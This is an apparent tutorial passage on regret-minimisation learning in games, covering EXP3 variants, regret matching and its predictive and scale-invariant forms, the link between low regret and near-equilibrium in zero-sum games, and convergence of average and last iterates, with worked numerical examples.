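- W is at least as large as the weight of any one action j. Since W starts at K, the logarithm of its growth is at least γ/K times the estimated total payoff of j, minus ln K.
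- The average of the estimates under the player's probabilities is Σ p_i(t) x̂_i(t), which is exactly the payoff received. The growth of ln W in one round is therefore at most about γ/K times that payoff, plus a small correction. The correction comes from the inequality e^z ≤ 1 + z + (e − 2)z², which holds for z ≤ 1. Exploration ensures this condition, since γx̂_i(t)/K cannot exceed 1.

Combining the two shows that the player's total payoff is nearly as large as the estimated total payoff of every action. Taking expectations turns the estimates into true payoffs. The term (K ln K)/γ is the loss from starting with equal weights, and the term in γ accounts for exploration and the correction.

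A larger γ raises the first term of the bound and lowers the second. If the player knows T in advance, setting γ = √(K ln K/((e − 1)T)) balances the two terms and gives expected regret of at most 2.63 √(TK ln K).

### The two bounds in numbers

For ten actions and a million rounds, the guarantees are as follows.

| | Regret matching | EXP3 with tuned γ |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs seen per round | 10 | 1 |
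| Bound on total regret | √(KT) ≈ 3,160 | 2.63 √(TK ln K) ≈ 12,600 |
| Bound on average regret | 0.0032 | 0.0126 |
| Regret that the bound covers | regret on expected payoffs, in every run | average over runs |

EXP3's bound is about four times as large as regret matching's (the factor is 2.63 √(ln 10)), so EXP3 would need about 16 million rounds to guarantee the average regret that regret matching guarantees after one million. The factor is small given that EXP3 sees only a tenth of the payoffs, partly because regret matching's bound is loose. The best worst-case regret under full feedback is about √((T/2) ln K), or 1,070 here. The gap between regret matching's bound and this figure widens with K because √K grows much faster than √(ln K).

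For bandit feedback, Auer and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee expected regret below √(KT)/20, which is about 160 here. In their construction, one action yields 1 with probability slightly above 1/2, and the others yield 1 with probability exactly 1/2. A player who divides T rounds among K actions tries each about T/K times, so chance alone moves each action's average by around √(K/T). An advantage of that size is hard to detect, and missing it for most of T rounds leads to regret of order √(KT). EXP3's bound therefore has the right order up to a factor of √(ln K), but the constants make its value here 80 times the lower bound.

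Worst-case bounds are also a poor guide to which rule is faster in practice. Nguyen and colleagues cite comparisons on benchmark games in which regret-matching solvers substantially outperformed solvers with stronger worst-case guarantees.

### What a constant exploration rate costs

EXP3 with a fixed γ is not Hannan consistent. Suppose one of K actions always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. The player draws uniformly in a fraction γ of the rounds and picks a zero-reward action in (K − 1)/K of those. The long-run average regret is therefore at least γ(1 − 1/K), which is 0.09 for ten actions and γ = 0.1.

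Published figures for the largest possible remainder differ. The theorem of Auer and colleagues leaves (e − 1)γ, or about 1.72γ, after dividing by T and letting T grow. Kovařík and Lisý write that exploration γ translates directly into γ-Hannan consistency. A small change to the 2002 proof supports the lower figure. The part of p_i(t) that depends on the weights is p_i(t) − γ/K, but when the proof bounds the growth of W, it drops the −γ/K from the term that is linear in the estimates. Keeping it changes the coefficient of the correction from e − 2, about 0.72, to e − 3, about −0.28. The correction then works in the player's favour and can be left out, so that

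expected regret ≤ γG + (K ln K)/γ.

The average regret is therefore at most γ + (K ln K)/(γT), which tends to γ as T grows. The example with one good action shows that this limit cannot be lowered below (1 − 1/K)γ. Setting γ = √(K ln K/T) makes the bound 2√(K ln K/T), which lowers the earlier constant from 2.63 to 2. For ten actions and a million rounds, the bound is 0.0096.

The limit of γ holds with probability 1 as well as in expectation. The proof's inequality holds in every run before expectations are taken, but with estimated payoffs instead of true ones. For a fixed γ, no estimate exceeds K/γ, so the average difference between estimated and true payoffs goes to zero by the law of large numbers.

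Uniform exploration similarly weakens the guarantees of other rules. In *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games*, Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues (2013) prove that an ε-Hannan-consistent rule becomes (ε + γ)-Hannan consistent if the player instead draws an action uniformly with probability γ and doesn't update the rule in those rounds.

Starting with a tiny γ can make the bound on average regret worse, because the player learns too slowly. For ten actions and a million rounds, the bound falls from 0.100 at γ = 0.1 to 0.012 at γ = 0.01, but rises to 0.024 at γ = 0.001. The remainder vanishes only if γ falls towards zero as play goes on, and γ must fall more slowly than 1/T so that (K ln K)/(γT) vanishes too.

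Auer and colleagues do this with Exp3.1, which restarts EXP3 whenever the leading action's estimated total nears a limit. Each restart quadruples the limit and halves γ. The expected regret is at most 10.5 √(GK ln K) + 13.8K + 2K ln K for every T, so the player does not need to know T in advance. In the running example this bound is about 0.051 per round, four times the bound for a player who knew T. Kovařík and Lisý describe a more general construction, in which the player uses a 1-Hannan-consistent rule, then a 1/2-Hannan-consistent one, then a 1/3-Hannan-consistent one, and so on, each for longer than the last. If the periods lengthen quickly enough, the whole sequence is Hannan consistent.

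### From expected regret to probability 1

A bound on expected regret is not enough for Hannan consistency, and EXP3's results can vary greatly between runs. The variance of a single estimate can approach 1/p_i(t), which may be of order √T when γ is tuned to T. Auer and colleagues note that the variance of the player's total payoff can then reach about T^(3/2), so the regret in one run may be as large as T^(3/4). For a million rounds that is about 32,000, or 0.032 per round, compared with the bound of 0.0126 on expected regret per round. The average regret in such runs still tends to zero, but at order T^(−1/4), so their total regret exceeds the √T rate.

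Their remedy, EXP3.P, adds a bonus to the estimate of every action in every round, including the actions that the player did not draw. The bonus is α/(p_i(t)√(KT)), with α = 2√(ln(KT/δ)), so it is largest for the actions with the noisiest estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, each action's estimated total plus its bonuses is at least its true total, and an unlucky series of draws cannot hide a good action for long. UCB also uses a bonus, but a player using EXP3.P still chooses at random. With the same probability, the regret is at most

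4 √(KT ln(KT/δ)) + 4 √((5/3) KT ln K) + 8 ln(KT/δ).

For ten actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, this guarantees an average regret of at most 0.083 in 99% of runs. This bound is more than six times EXP3's bound on expected regret.

With δ fixed at 0.01, the bound can still fail in 1% of runs. EXP3.P.1 therefore restarts EXP3.P with twice as many rounds and a smaller δ each time. Setting δ = 1/T² makes the sum of the failure probabilities over all T finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 the bound then fails for only finitely many T, so the rule is Hannan consistent.

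EXP3-IX, a later variant analysed by Gergely Neu, limits the noise without uniform draws. It uses losses (1 minus the payoff) and divides the observed loss by p_i(t) + γ instead of p_i(t). The estimates are slightly too low on average, but none exceeds 1/γ. This gives a regret bound of order √(TK ln K) that holds with high probability.

The bandit proofs of Auer and colleagues assume that all payoffs are fixed before play begins. In self-play, the payoffs depend on another learner who reacts to earlier rounds. The best fixed action can then differ from run to run, and comparing expected totals would miss this. Auer and colleagues state that their results still hold against an opponent who knows the player's rule and all the player's past draws, but they leave the "easy but lengthy" check to the reader. From this they conclude that EXP3.P.1 is Hannan consistent for a player who knows only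 their own actions and the range of the payoffs, and who never sees the other players' moves.

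## Why small regret for both players gives a near-equilibrium

The bounds for regret matching and EXP3 compare a player's performance with that of the player's own best fixed action, and do not involve equilibrium. But if both players of a matrix game have small regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra. *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (2018) calls this a folk theorem. Its best-known uses are in Freund and Schapire's *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996) and Blum and Mansour's *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* (2007), which derive the minimax theorem from it.

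### The proof

Let x_t and y_t be the mixed strategies that players 1 and 2 use in round t, and let x̄ and ȳ be their averages over T rounds. Let g be player 1's average expected payoff, which is the mean of u(x_t, y_t).

1. If player 1 had chosen row i in every round, the average payoff would have been the mean of u(i, y_t). Each u(i, y_t) is a sum of the entries in row i weighted by y_t, so averaging over rounds just averages the weights, and the result is u(i, ȳ). The best fixed row in hindsight would therefore have earned max_i u(i, ȳ), which is exactly what a best response to ȳ earns.
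2. Player 1's average regret is the difference between this and the actual payoff: r₁ = max_i u(i, ȳ) − g.
3. Player 2 receives 1 minus player 1's payoff. The best fixed column would have earned 1 − min_j u(x̄, j), and player 2 actually earned 1 − g, so r₂ = g − min_j u(x̄, j).
4. Adding the two regrets cancels g:

r₁ + r₂ = max_i u(i, ȳ) − min_j u(x̄, j).

The right side is the exploitability of the pair (x̄, ȳ). In a matrix game, the sum of the two average regrets equals the exploitability, so neither player can gain more than r₁ + r₂ by deviating from the average strategies. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) uses the same identity. The 2018 folk theorem also covers convex losses, where an average strategy can do better than the average of the rounds, so the sum of the regrets is only an upper bound on the exploitability. *Optimistic Online Learning in Symmetric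 Cone Games* (2025) proves the same upper bound for a wider class of games, whose strategies need not be probability distributions.

When each player has ten actions, regret matching guarantees each an average regret of at most 0.0032 after a million rounds, so the exploitability is at most 0.0063. If the players' total regret stays below a constant, as in *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025), the exploitability falls at the faster rate of 1/T.

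This is why the average regrets of 1/6 and 1/24 in the three-round example of regret matching added up to the exploitability of 5/24. Player 1's expected payoffs in the three rounds were 3/8, 0 and 3/8, so their average, g, was 1/4.

The identity fixes only the total, 5/24 = 10/48. How that total splits between the players depends on what we measure. The payoff of the two average strategies against each other is 13/48, and the value of the game is 1/3 = 16/48.

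| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 8/48 | 2/48 | 10/48 |
| Gain from deviating alone from the average pair | 7/48 | 3/48 | 10/48 |
| Loss of the player's average strategy, relative to the value, against a best response | 6/48 | 4/48 | 10/48 |

Player 2's average strategy can lose 4/48 to a best response, which is twice player 2's own regret. A player who knows only their own regret therefore cannot tell how exploitable their average strategy is, because that also depends on the opponent's regret.

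### 2ε or 4ε

Suppose both players are ε-Hannan consistent. For any δ > 0, with probability 1, each player's average regret eventually stays below ε + δ/2, so the exploitability of their average strategies stays below 2ε + δ. These strategies then form a (2ε + δ)-equilibrium.

The factor of 2 cannot be lowered. Suppose ten rounds of matching pennies, in which player 1 wins if the coins match, turn out as follows.

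| Number of rounds | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 3 | 4 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 2 | 1 |

Player 1 wins 4 of the ten rounds and would have won 5 by always showing heads. Player 2 wins 6 and would have won 7 by always showing tails. Both average regrets are 0.1. Player 1 shows heads in 70% of the rounds and player 2 in 50%, and these frequencies give player 1 an expected payoff of 0.5. If player 2 switched to always showing tails, player 1 would get only 0.3, so player 2 would gain 0.2, or 2ε. Two 0.1-Hannan-consistent rules can repeat these ten rounds forever. Each plays its part as long as the opponent does the same, and switches permanently to a Hannan-consistent rule if the opponent deviates.

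Lisý and colleagues get 4ε instead because they bound each player's distance from the value v separately. In the long run, player 1's small regret keeps g at or above v − ε, and player 2's keeps it at or below v + ε. A best response to ȳ earns at most ε more than g, so at most v + 2ε. By the same reasoning, a best response to x̄ cannot push player 1 below v − 2ε. These two limits are 4ε apart.

Each limit is correct, but they cannot both be reached at once, because the upper one requires g = v + ε and the lower one requires g = v − ε. The ten rounds above reach the lower limit, since player 1's frequencies guarantee only 0.3 in a game with value 0.5. Player 2's frequencies lose nothing to a best response. Adding the regrets before comparing anything with v gives a bound of 2ε under the same assumptions.

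Lisý and colleagues justify the last doubling with an example in which the value is 0.5 and the best responses to the two strategies yield 0.6 and 0.4. Each payoff is 0.1 from the value, yet player 2 can gain 0.2 by deviating. This happens in matching pennies with payoffs of 0.6 for a match and 0.4 for a mismatch when both players always show heads. We need the doubling if we know only the two separate distances from the value, but the regrets also limit the sum of those distances.

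### Where the proof uses each premise

Step 4 relies on the zero-sum premise. The actual average payoff g can differ from the payoff when the average strategies play each other, as in the three-round example (12/48 versus 13/48). In a zero-sum game this difference does not matter, because player 2's regret contains the same g with the opposite sign, so the two terms cancel. If the payoffs do not add up to a constant, the terms do not cancel, and small regrets no longer guarantee a near-equilibrium.

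Step 1 requires a two-player game. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang, 2026) points out that even if the players randomise independently in every round, their play can be correlated over many rounds because their strategies change together. In the ten rounds above, both players showed heads in the same round three times, while independent play with the same frequencies would give 3.5 such rounds on average. With two players, this correlation doesn't affect the payoff of a fixed row, which depends only on how often player 2 used each column.

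With three players, correlation between the opponents' moves can matter. Suppose players 2 and 3 each show a coin, and the two coins always match, with heads in half the rounds and tails in the other half. If player 1 can bet that the coins will match, the bet wins every round. If players 2 and 3 instead use their average strategies, each shows heads or tails independently with equal probability, and the bet wins only half the time.

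Hartline explains that, for any number of players, play without external regret corresponds to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of play in which no player would gain by switching to a fixed action chosen beforehand. He adds that this notion coincides with Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, which is true of the players' separate averages but not of the joint distribution. Suppose two people playing rock-paper-scissors tie in every round, using each action a third of the time. Neither has any external regret, and each player's average play is the equilibrium strategy, but their joint play is far from independent.

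Step 1 also assumes that the matrix and the available actions stay the same. If the entries changed between rounds, the average payoff of a fixed row would depend on when player 2 used each column as well as how often. Games with several stages raise this difficulty.

*Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (Schwarz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which chance limits the available actions, as dice do in backgammon. In these games, the usual link between external regret and equilibrium does not apply directly, because the best fixed action may be unavailable. One remedy is to add chance moves that reveal the available actions and treat each possible set as a separate situation, but this can make the game exponentially larger.

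### A proof of the minimax theorem

The four steps never use the value of the game, so they can help prove that the value exists. Let a = max_x min_y u(x, y) and b = min_y max_x u(x, y) be the two sides of the minimax theorem. The maximizing player does at least as well moving second as moving first, so a ≤ b.

Player 2 could announce ȳ, so b is at most max_i u(i, ȳ). Player 1 could announce x̄, so a is at least min_j u(x̄, j). Hence b − a ≤ r₁ + r₂. If both players have K actions and use regret matching, r₁ + r₂ is at most 2√K/√T, which goes to zero as T grows. But b − a depends only on the matrix, so it must be zero, which is the minimax theorem. The proof of regret matching's bound only adds up squared regrets and does not use the minimax theorem, so the argument is not circular.

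Blum and Mansour present this as a proof by contradiction, in which two learners play until their average regrets are too small for there to be a gap between a and b. Freund and Schapire need only one learner. In each round, the opponent sees the learner's mixed strategy, but not the action drawn from it, and plays a best response. The opponent does at least as well in every round as any fixed action would, so their regret is never positive. The exploitability of the average strategies is then at most the learner's average regret.

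Their learner keeps a weight for each of its n actions and lowers it according to the loss that the action would have caused, which requires full feedback. With suitable tuning, the average regret is at most

√(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T.

Even with a million actions, this is about 0.054 after 10,000 rounds. The opponent can always answer with a single action, so its average strategy over T rounds mixes at most T actions, however many are available. The method is therefore a practical way to approximately solve large matrix games. The later article *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) develops the proof and the method, with bounds that hold against any opponent and for any finite number of rounds.

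### Action frequencies and average strategies

The proof above measures regret with expected payoffs, and its conclusion is about the average strategies. The definition of Hannan consistency uses the drawn actions instead. The same four steps apply to these if we treat each drawn action as a strategy with probability 1, and x̄ and ȳ then become the frequencies with which the players took each action. Lisý and colleagues note that earlier tree-search programs generally output average strategies when they used regret matching and frequencies when they used EXP3.

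In the long run the choice makes no difference. For a given action, the frequency minus the average probability is the mean over all rounds of

(1 if the player drew the action, otherwise 0) − (the probability of drawing it).

This term always lies between −1 and 1, and its expected value given everything that happened before the round is zero. By the law of large numbers for martingale differences, its mean over the rounds therefore tends to zero with probability 1. This law does not require the rounds to be independent, so it applies even though each strategy depends on earlier draws.

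After finitely many rounds, the frequencies are noisier. The variance of each term is at most 1/4, so the standard deviation of the mean is at most 1/(2√T), or 0.005 after 10,000 rounds. With few rounds the noise can be large. If both players had tossed fair coins in the ten rounds of matching pennies above, their average strategies would be an exact equilibrium, but the frequencies of their actual moves would have an exploitability of 0.2.

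### Approaching a set of equilibria

When exploitability goes to zero, the pair of average strategies gets arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria. Nguyen and colleagues explain why this holds for a general sequence of strategy pairs. Exploitability is continuous and is zero only at equilibria, and the set of all strategy pairs is closed and bounded. Exploitability therefore has a positive minimum over the pairs that are at least a given distance from the equilibria. If there is only one equilibrium, the averages converge to it, even if the strategies used in individual rounds keep cycling.

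If a game has several equilibria, the average strategies may keep moving among them. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) therefore states the result as convergence to the set of equilibria, and Kovařík and Lisý note that when they write of convergence to "a" Nash equilibrium, the nearest one may change over time. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies has a copper coin and a silver coin, and shows heads half the time. The choice of coin doesn't affect the payoffs. If player 1 uses copper for heads in the first round, silver in the next two, copper in the next four, and so on in blocks that double in length, the share of heads shown with copper will swing between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. This switching doesn't affect either player's regret, and the averages still approach the set of equilibria.

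Exploitability also measures differences in payoff, so strategies with low exploitability can still be far from any equilibrium. If a match in matching pennies paid 0.51 and a mismatch 0.49, two players who always showed heads would have an exploitability of just 0.02, although the only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time.

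## Average, best and last strategies, and how fast they approach equilibrium

Small regret for both players brings their average strategies close to equilibrium, but the strategies they use in any single round may still be far from it. One can therefore measure progress after T rounds by the exploitability of the average strategies, the best pair used so far (the best iterate), or the pair used in the final round (the last iterate).

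### Why current strategies can spiral outward

Multiplicative weights is related to EXP3 but uses full feedback. After each round, the player multiplies every action's weight by e^(ηx), where x is the payoff the action would have earned and η is the learning rate, and then chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (Lee, Kroer and Luo, 2021) cites a 2018 result by Bailey and Piliouras that this rule diverges even in simple games.

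Matching pennies is such a game. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. With η = 1 and a start slightly away from equilibrium, play develops as follows.

| Round | p | q | Exploitability of current pair | Exploitability of average pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.187 | 0.139 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.213 | 0.106 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.351 | 0.065 |
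| 15 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.375 | 0.064 |

Player 1 wants to match player 2 and moves towards the side player 2 favours, while player 2 moves away from the side player 1 favours. Their strategies circle the equilibrium about once every 14 rounds and end up farther from it than they started.

The outward movement follows from the geometry of the update. Let a = ln(p/(1 − p)) and b = ln(q/(1 − q)) be the players' log-odds of showing heads. In one round, a changes by η(2q − 1) and b by −η(2p − 1). Now take the function

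H = −ln[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)],

which is lowest at the equilibrium. As a function of a and b, it is strictly convex and has slope (2p − 1, 2q − 1). The step is at right angles to this slope, so it runs along a tangent to the current level curve of H. A tangent to a level curve of a strictly convex function lies outside the curve, so H rises in every round unless the players start exactly at equilibrium. A smaller η slows this movement but does not stop it.

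The average strategy is closer to equilibrium because deviations on either side cancel out. Over T rounds, the total change in a is η times the sum of 2q − 1, so the average of q differs from 1/2 by that change divided by 2ηT. After 15 rounds, a has risen by 1.35, so the average of q is 0.545, although q has ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.

### From 1/√T to 1/T

The general regret bounds guarantee that the exploitability of the average strategy falls at a rate of 1/√T. No learning rule can do better against an opponent who plays at random, but an opponent in self-play is also a learner and often changes strategy only gradually. The last round's payoffs are then a good forecast of the next round's.

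Predictive rules, also called optimistic rules, use this forecast. When choosing a strategy, the player counts the latest payoffs twice, once as history and once as a prediction. When the actual payoffs arrive, they replace the predicted ones. With this change, multiplicative weights spirals inward from the same start in matching pennies. By round 15, p is 0.497 and q is 0.511, so the exploitability of the current pair is 0.015 instead of 0.375.

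Syrgkanis and colleagues identified in 2015 the inequality behind the faster rate, known as "regret bounded by variation in utilities" (RVU). Let u_t be the vector of payoffs that the player's actions would bring in round t, and x_t the player's strategy. The inequality, as Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, state it, is

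regret ≤ α + β Σ ‖u_t − u_(t−1)‖² − c Σ ‖x_t − x_(t−1)‖²,

for positive constants α, β and c. The first sum is the cost of wrong predictions, and the second is a credit for the player's own movement.

One player's movement causes the other's prediction errors. In a matrix game, player 1's payoffs change only when player 2's strategy does, and by at most a constant L times as much. Player 1's cost is therefore at most βL² times the sum of player 2's squared movements, while player 2's own inequality contains a credit of c times the same sum. If βL² ≤ c, the credits cover the costs when we add the two players' inequalities, which leaves

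regret of player 1 + regret of player 2 ≤ 2α.

The exploitability of the average pair is this sum divided by T, so it is at most 2α/T. For standard optimistic methods, β is proportional to η, while α and c are proportional to 1/η. A small enough η therefore satisfies the condition but also makes α larger.

Nguyen and colleagues note that 1/T is the best possible worst-case rate for averages that weight all rounds equally. Such averages retain early mistakes because the first round's strategy still has weight 1/T, however well the players do later.

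Plain RM+, which resets negative regret totals to zero, also benefits from steady payoffs without making predictions. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) prove in *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization* that its regret is at most √(K − 1) times the total change in payoffs, measured by adding up the changes themselves instead of their squares. The bound also subtracts nothing for the player's own movement, so the cancellation above does not follow. It still gives constant regret under alternating play in potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from switching, but these games are generally not zero-sum.

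### Why prediction alone is not enough for regret matching

Predictive RM+ (PRM+) adds the latest regrets to the totals a second time before choosing the next strategy. If Q_i(t) is the clipped regret total for action i and d_i(t) is its regret in the last round, the next strategy is proportional to [Q_i(t) + d_i(t)]₊. The rule can be unstable because the strategy depends only on the proportions of the totals. With two actions, adding 1 to the first total raises that action's probability from 0.50 to 0.52 if both totals start at 10, but to 0.92 if both start at 0.1.

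The length of the vector of totals acts as the inverse of a learning rate. In PRM+ this length can shrink, which makes the strategy more volatile. Farina and colleagues pointed this out in 2023 with a 3×3 game.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The game is easy to solve by hand. In equilibrium, player 1 plays the rows with probabilities 1/12, 1/12 and 5/6, player 2 plays the columns with probabilities 1/3, 5/12 and 1/4, and the value is 1/4. But when both players use PRM+ and update at the same time, their average strategies approach this equilibrium at a rate of only about 1/√T in Zhang and colleagues' numerical runs. One player's regret becomes negative, which is good for that player, but the accompanying swings in strategy make the other player's predictions less accurate. The slow rate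 on this game was observed numerically and is not a proved lower bound.

Farina and colleagues also proposed a smoothed version that achieves a 1/T rate, but it needs a tuned parameter and tends to be slower in practice. The scale-invariant method of Zhang and colleagues, first released in October 2025, needs no tuning. It adds the predicted payoffs to the regret totals, then subtracts one number from every entry so that the clipped vector keeps its previous length. Suppose the totals are (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and the predicted payoffs are (0.3, 0.1). Their sum is (0.6, 0.5), and subtracting 0.2 from both entries gives (0.4, 0.3), also of length 0.5, so the probability of the first action rises from 3/7 to 4/7.

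Once the real payoffs are known, the player adds only the prediction error, minus its average under the strategy just used. This correction is at right angles to the vector that produced the strategy, so adding it cannot make the vector shorter. Because the vector's length never falls, the method satisfies an RVU-type inequality, and Zhang and colleagues prove rates of 1/T for the average iterate and 1/√T for the best iterate. Their main version evaluates the payoffs twice per round to improve its predictions.

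### Taking turns to update

Practical solvers usually alternate updates between the players. Player 1 chooses a new strategy, player 2 observes its payoffs against that strategy and updates, and player 1 then observes its payoffs against player 2's new strategy. The poker programs Cepheus and Libratus both used this method. Alternating PRM+ has been the strongest solver on most benchmark games, but Nguyen and colleagues note that nobody has proved a general convergence guarantee for it, even in matrix games.

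The usual proof fails because the two players' regrets are no longer computed from the same pairs of strategies. Player 1 compares x_t with its alternatives against y_t, whereas player 2 compares the older y_(t−1) with its alternatives against x_t. Their average payoffs therefore do not cancel when we add the regrets.

Nguyen and colleagues restore the cancellation by using alternating regret. Under alternating updates, y_t is played against both x_t and x_(t+1), so this regret measures how much better the best fixed action would have done against both. The two players' alternating regrets add up to 2T times the exploitability of the average pair, apart from a term no larger than the range of the payoffs. If each player's alternating regret satisfies an RVU-type inequality with suitable constants, the exploitability falls at a rate of 1/T.

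They prove such an inequality for two rules. One is the length-preserving method with a single payoff evaluation per round. The other is half prediction, which makes the next strategy proportional to

[Q_i(t) + ½ d_i(t)]₊.

Under half prediction, the regret vector can still become shorter, but its squared length minus half the square of its latest change never falls, which is enough for the proof. The multiplier 1/2 is the only fixed one for which the inequality holds on every bounded payoff sequence. Other multipliers might still achieve 1/T in self-play, where the payoffs are not arbitrary, but this would need a different proof. In one numerical example, a multiplier of 1/3 gives a rate of about 1/√T for the average, and the last iterate is still oscillating after a billion rounds.

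For single rounds, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the squared exploitabilities of all the pairs used add up to at most a constant C. The smallest of the first T squares is therefore at most C/T, so the best iterate has exploitability at most √(C/T). Because the sum is bounded, the squares also tend to zero, so the last iterate approaches the set of equilibria. They prove separately that, for both rules, the last iterate converges to one particular equilibrium, even if the game has several.

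The order of updates can decide whether this happens. Nguyen and colleagues add a fourth, strictly worse action to rock-paper-scissors.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Fourth** | −4 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The only equilibrium mixes rock, paper and scissors evenly. If both players start with uniform play, use half prediction and update simultaneously, they move to (2/5, 3/10, 3/10, 0) in round 2 and never use the fourth action again. Without that action, they would have started at the equilibrium and stayed there. From round 2 on, the two players' strategies remain identical to each other, and the exploitability of the current pair stays above about 0.58 in the limit. If the players alternate updates instead, their current strategies converge to the equilibrium from the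 same start. The average strategies converge in both cases, because half prediction keeps each player's regret at order √T or below.

### Linear convergence of the last iterate

The last iterate is not limited to a rate of 1/T, because it does not average in early mistakes. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, Li and Huang (2026) consider the length-preserving method with one payoff evaluation per round. They prove that, under certain conditions, its exploitability eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round (linear convergence).

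The main result assumes a unique equilibrium in which every unused action is strictly worse than those in use. Near such an equilibrium, clipping keeps the unused actions at probability zero, and the remaining probabilities follow a smooth recursion. Li and Huang extend the local result to games with several equilibria, provided unused actions are also strictly worse at the limit.

Linear convergence also requires a small enough effective learning rate. The method sets this rate itself through the lengths of the regret vectors, which Li and Huang prove converge to finite limits. Let ε be the limiting rate times the largest singular value of the payoff matrix, after restricting the matrix to the actions in use and subtracting the game's value from every entry. Then ε must be below 1/√3 for simultaneous updates and below 2/3 for alternating ones. Above these thresholds, the equilibrium repels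 almost all nearby starting points.

At best, each round multiplies exploitability by 1/√2 under either schedule, which cuts it tenfold in about seven rounds. Linear convergence is much slower at ε = 0.1, where a tenfold reduction takes about 450 rounds with simultaneous updates and 230 with alternating ones.

In tests on 240 random games with 3 to 50 actions, exploitability fell below 10⁻⁸ within the time limit in 236 games with simultaneous updates and in 238 with alternating ones. All 163 games that passed a test for a unique mixed equilibrium met the learning-rate condition under both schedules. It is still unknown whether every run that starts with zero regrets must meet it. A user can confirm the condition during a run only if they know the equilibrium.

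### Removing exploration from the average

If a player with K actions explores at a fixed rate γ, their average strategy σ̄ contains a share γ of uniform play. Without that share, the average learned strategy is

μ̄(i) = (σ̄(i) − γ/K)/(1 − γ).

With ten actions and γ = 0.1, this changes a frequency of 0.91 to 1 and a frequency of 0.01 to 0.

Kovařík and Lisý state that removing exploration in this way lowers the long-run bound on each player's exploitability from 2γ to γ in a matrix game with Hannan-consistent learners. A player's exploitability is how much their strategy loses to a best response, relative to the game's value. In their experiments with EXP3 and exploration of 0.2, removing exploration brought a large improvement, and they suggest always doing so.

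However, the bound of γ does not hold in every matrix game. The proof sketch assumes that player 1's regret bound still holds when only the rounds in which player 2 did not explore are counted. But player 1 learns to reply to all of player 2's moves, including the exploratory ones, and player 2's learned strategy may compensate for its own exploration. Suppose player 2 in matching pennies has three moves that show heads and one that shows tails, and explores uniformly in a fraction γ = 0.2 of rounds. Player 2 then shows heads 75% of the time when exploring, so it learns to show heads only 43.75% of the time otherwise, which brings the total to 50%. Player 1 cannot exploit this full average, but if the exploration is removed, player 1 can win 56.25% of rounds by always showing tails.

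A larger game exceeds the bound itself. Each player has ten actions, eight of them identical, and γ = 0.1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Columns 3–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| **Rows 3–10** | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |

The value is 0.85, since player 1 can guarantee that much with row 1 and player 2 can concede no more than that with column 1. When they are not exploring, Hannan-consistent learners settle on row 1 and column 2, because each is the better reply to the other with exploration. Player 1 earns 0.926 with row 1 and 0.919 with row 2 against column 2 with exploration, while player 2 concedes 0.847 with column 2 and 0.85 with column 1 against row 1 with exploration. Once we remove the exploration, player 2 always uses column 2 and player 1 can earn 1 with row 2, so player 2's exploitability is 0.15, which is more than γ. It is only 0.076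 with exploration left in.

A weaker bound does hold. Let m be the average payoff when the learned strategies play each other. Exploration contributes at most γ to any payoff, so if player 1's learner has no regret, no row can earn more than m + γ/(1 − γ) against player 2's average learned strategy. By the same reasoning, no column can reduce the payoff of player 1's average learned strategy below m − γ/(1 − γ). The exploitability of the pair is therefore at most 2γ/(1 − γ), or 0.22 for γ = 0.1. Removing exploration is still a sensible default given the experiments, but in small enough games it is worth computing exploitability both with and without exploration.

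### When to store the average

Storing an average strategy takes a second table as large as the one for the current strategy, and averaging is usually impossible when a neural network represents the strategy. The extra table is worthwhile for multiplicative weights, regret matching and RM+ because their current strategies can cycle or diverge. According to Lee and colleagues, this can also happen with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which applies such rules at every decision point of a sequential game.

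The average strategy is also the safer output when players learn from sampled payoffs. Kovařík and Lisý call it naive to use the last strategy of a tree search, because that strategy is often very exploitable. The last-iterate results above assume full feedback, with no sampling noise.

With full feedback, the last iterate is enough in a matrix game if both players use a rule with proven last-iterate convergence, such as half prediction with alternating updates. The last iterate can also work well without such a proof. Lee and colleagues mention a 2015 finding that CFR+, a version of CFR that uses RM+, produced a last strategy that was better than its average strategy in heads-up limit Texas hold'em.

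A weighted average reduces the influence of early rounds but still needs the second table. Nguyen and colleagues tested one on 15 sequential games, with weights that grew so fast that a strategy from halfway through a run counted less than a ten-millionth as much as the last one. In most of the games, the weighted average and the last iterate were both much less exploitable than the uniform average, and the weighted average was usually slightly better than the last iterate.

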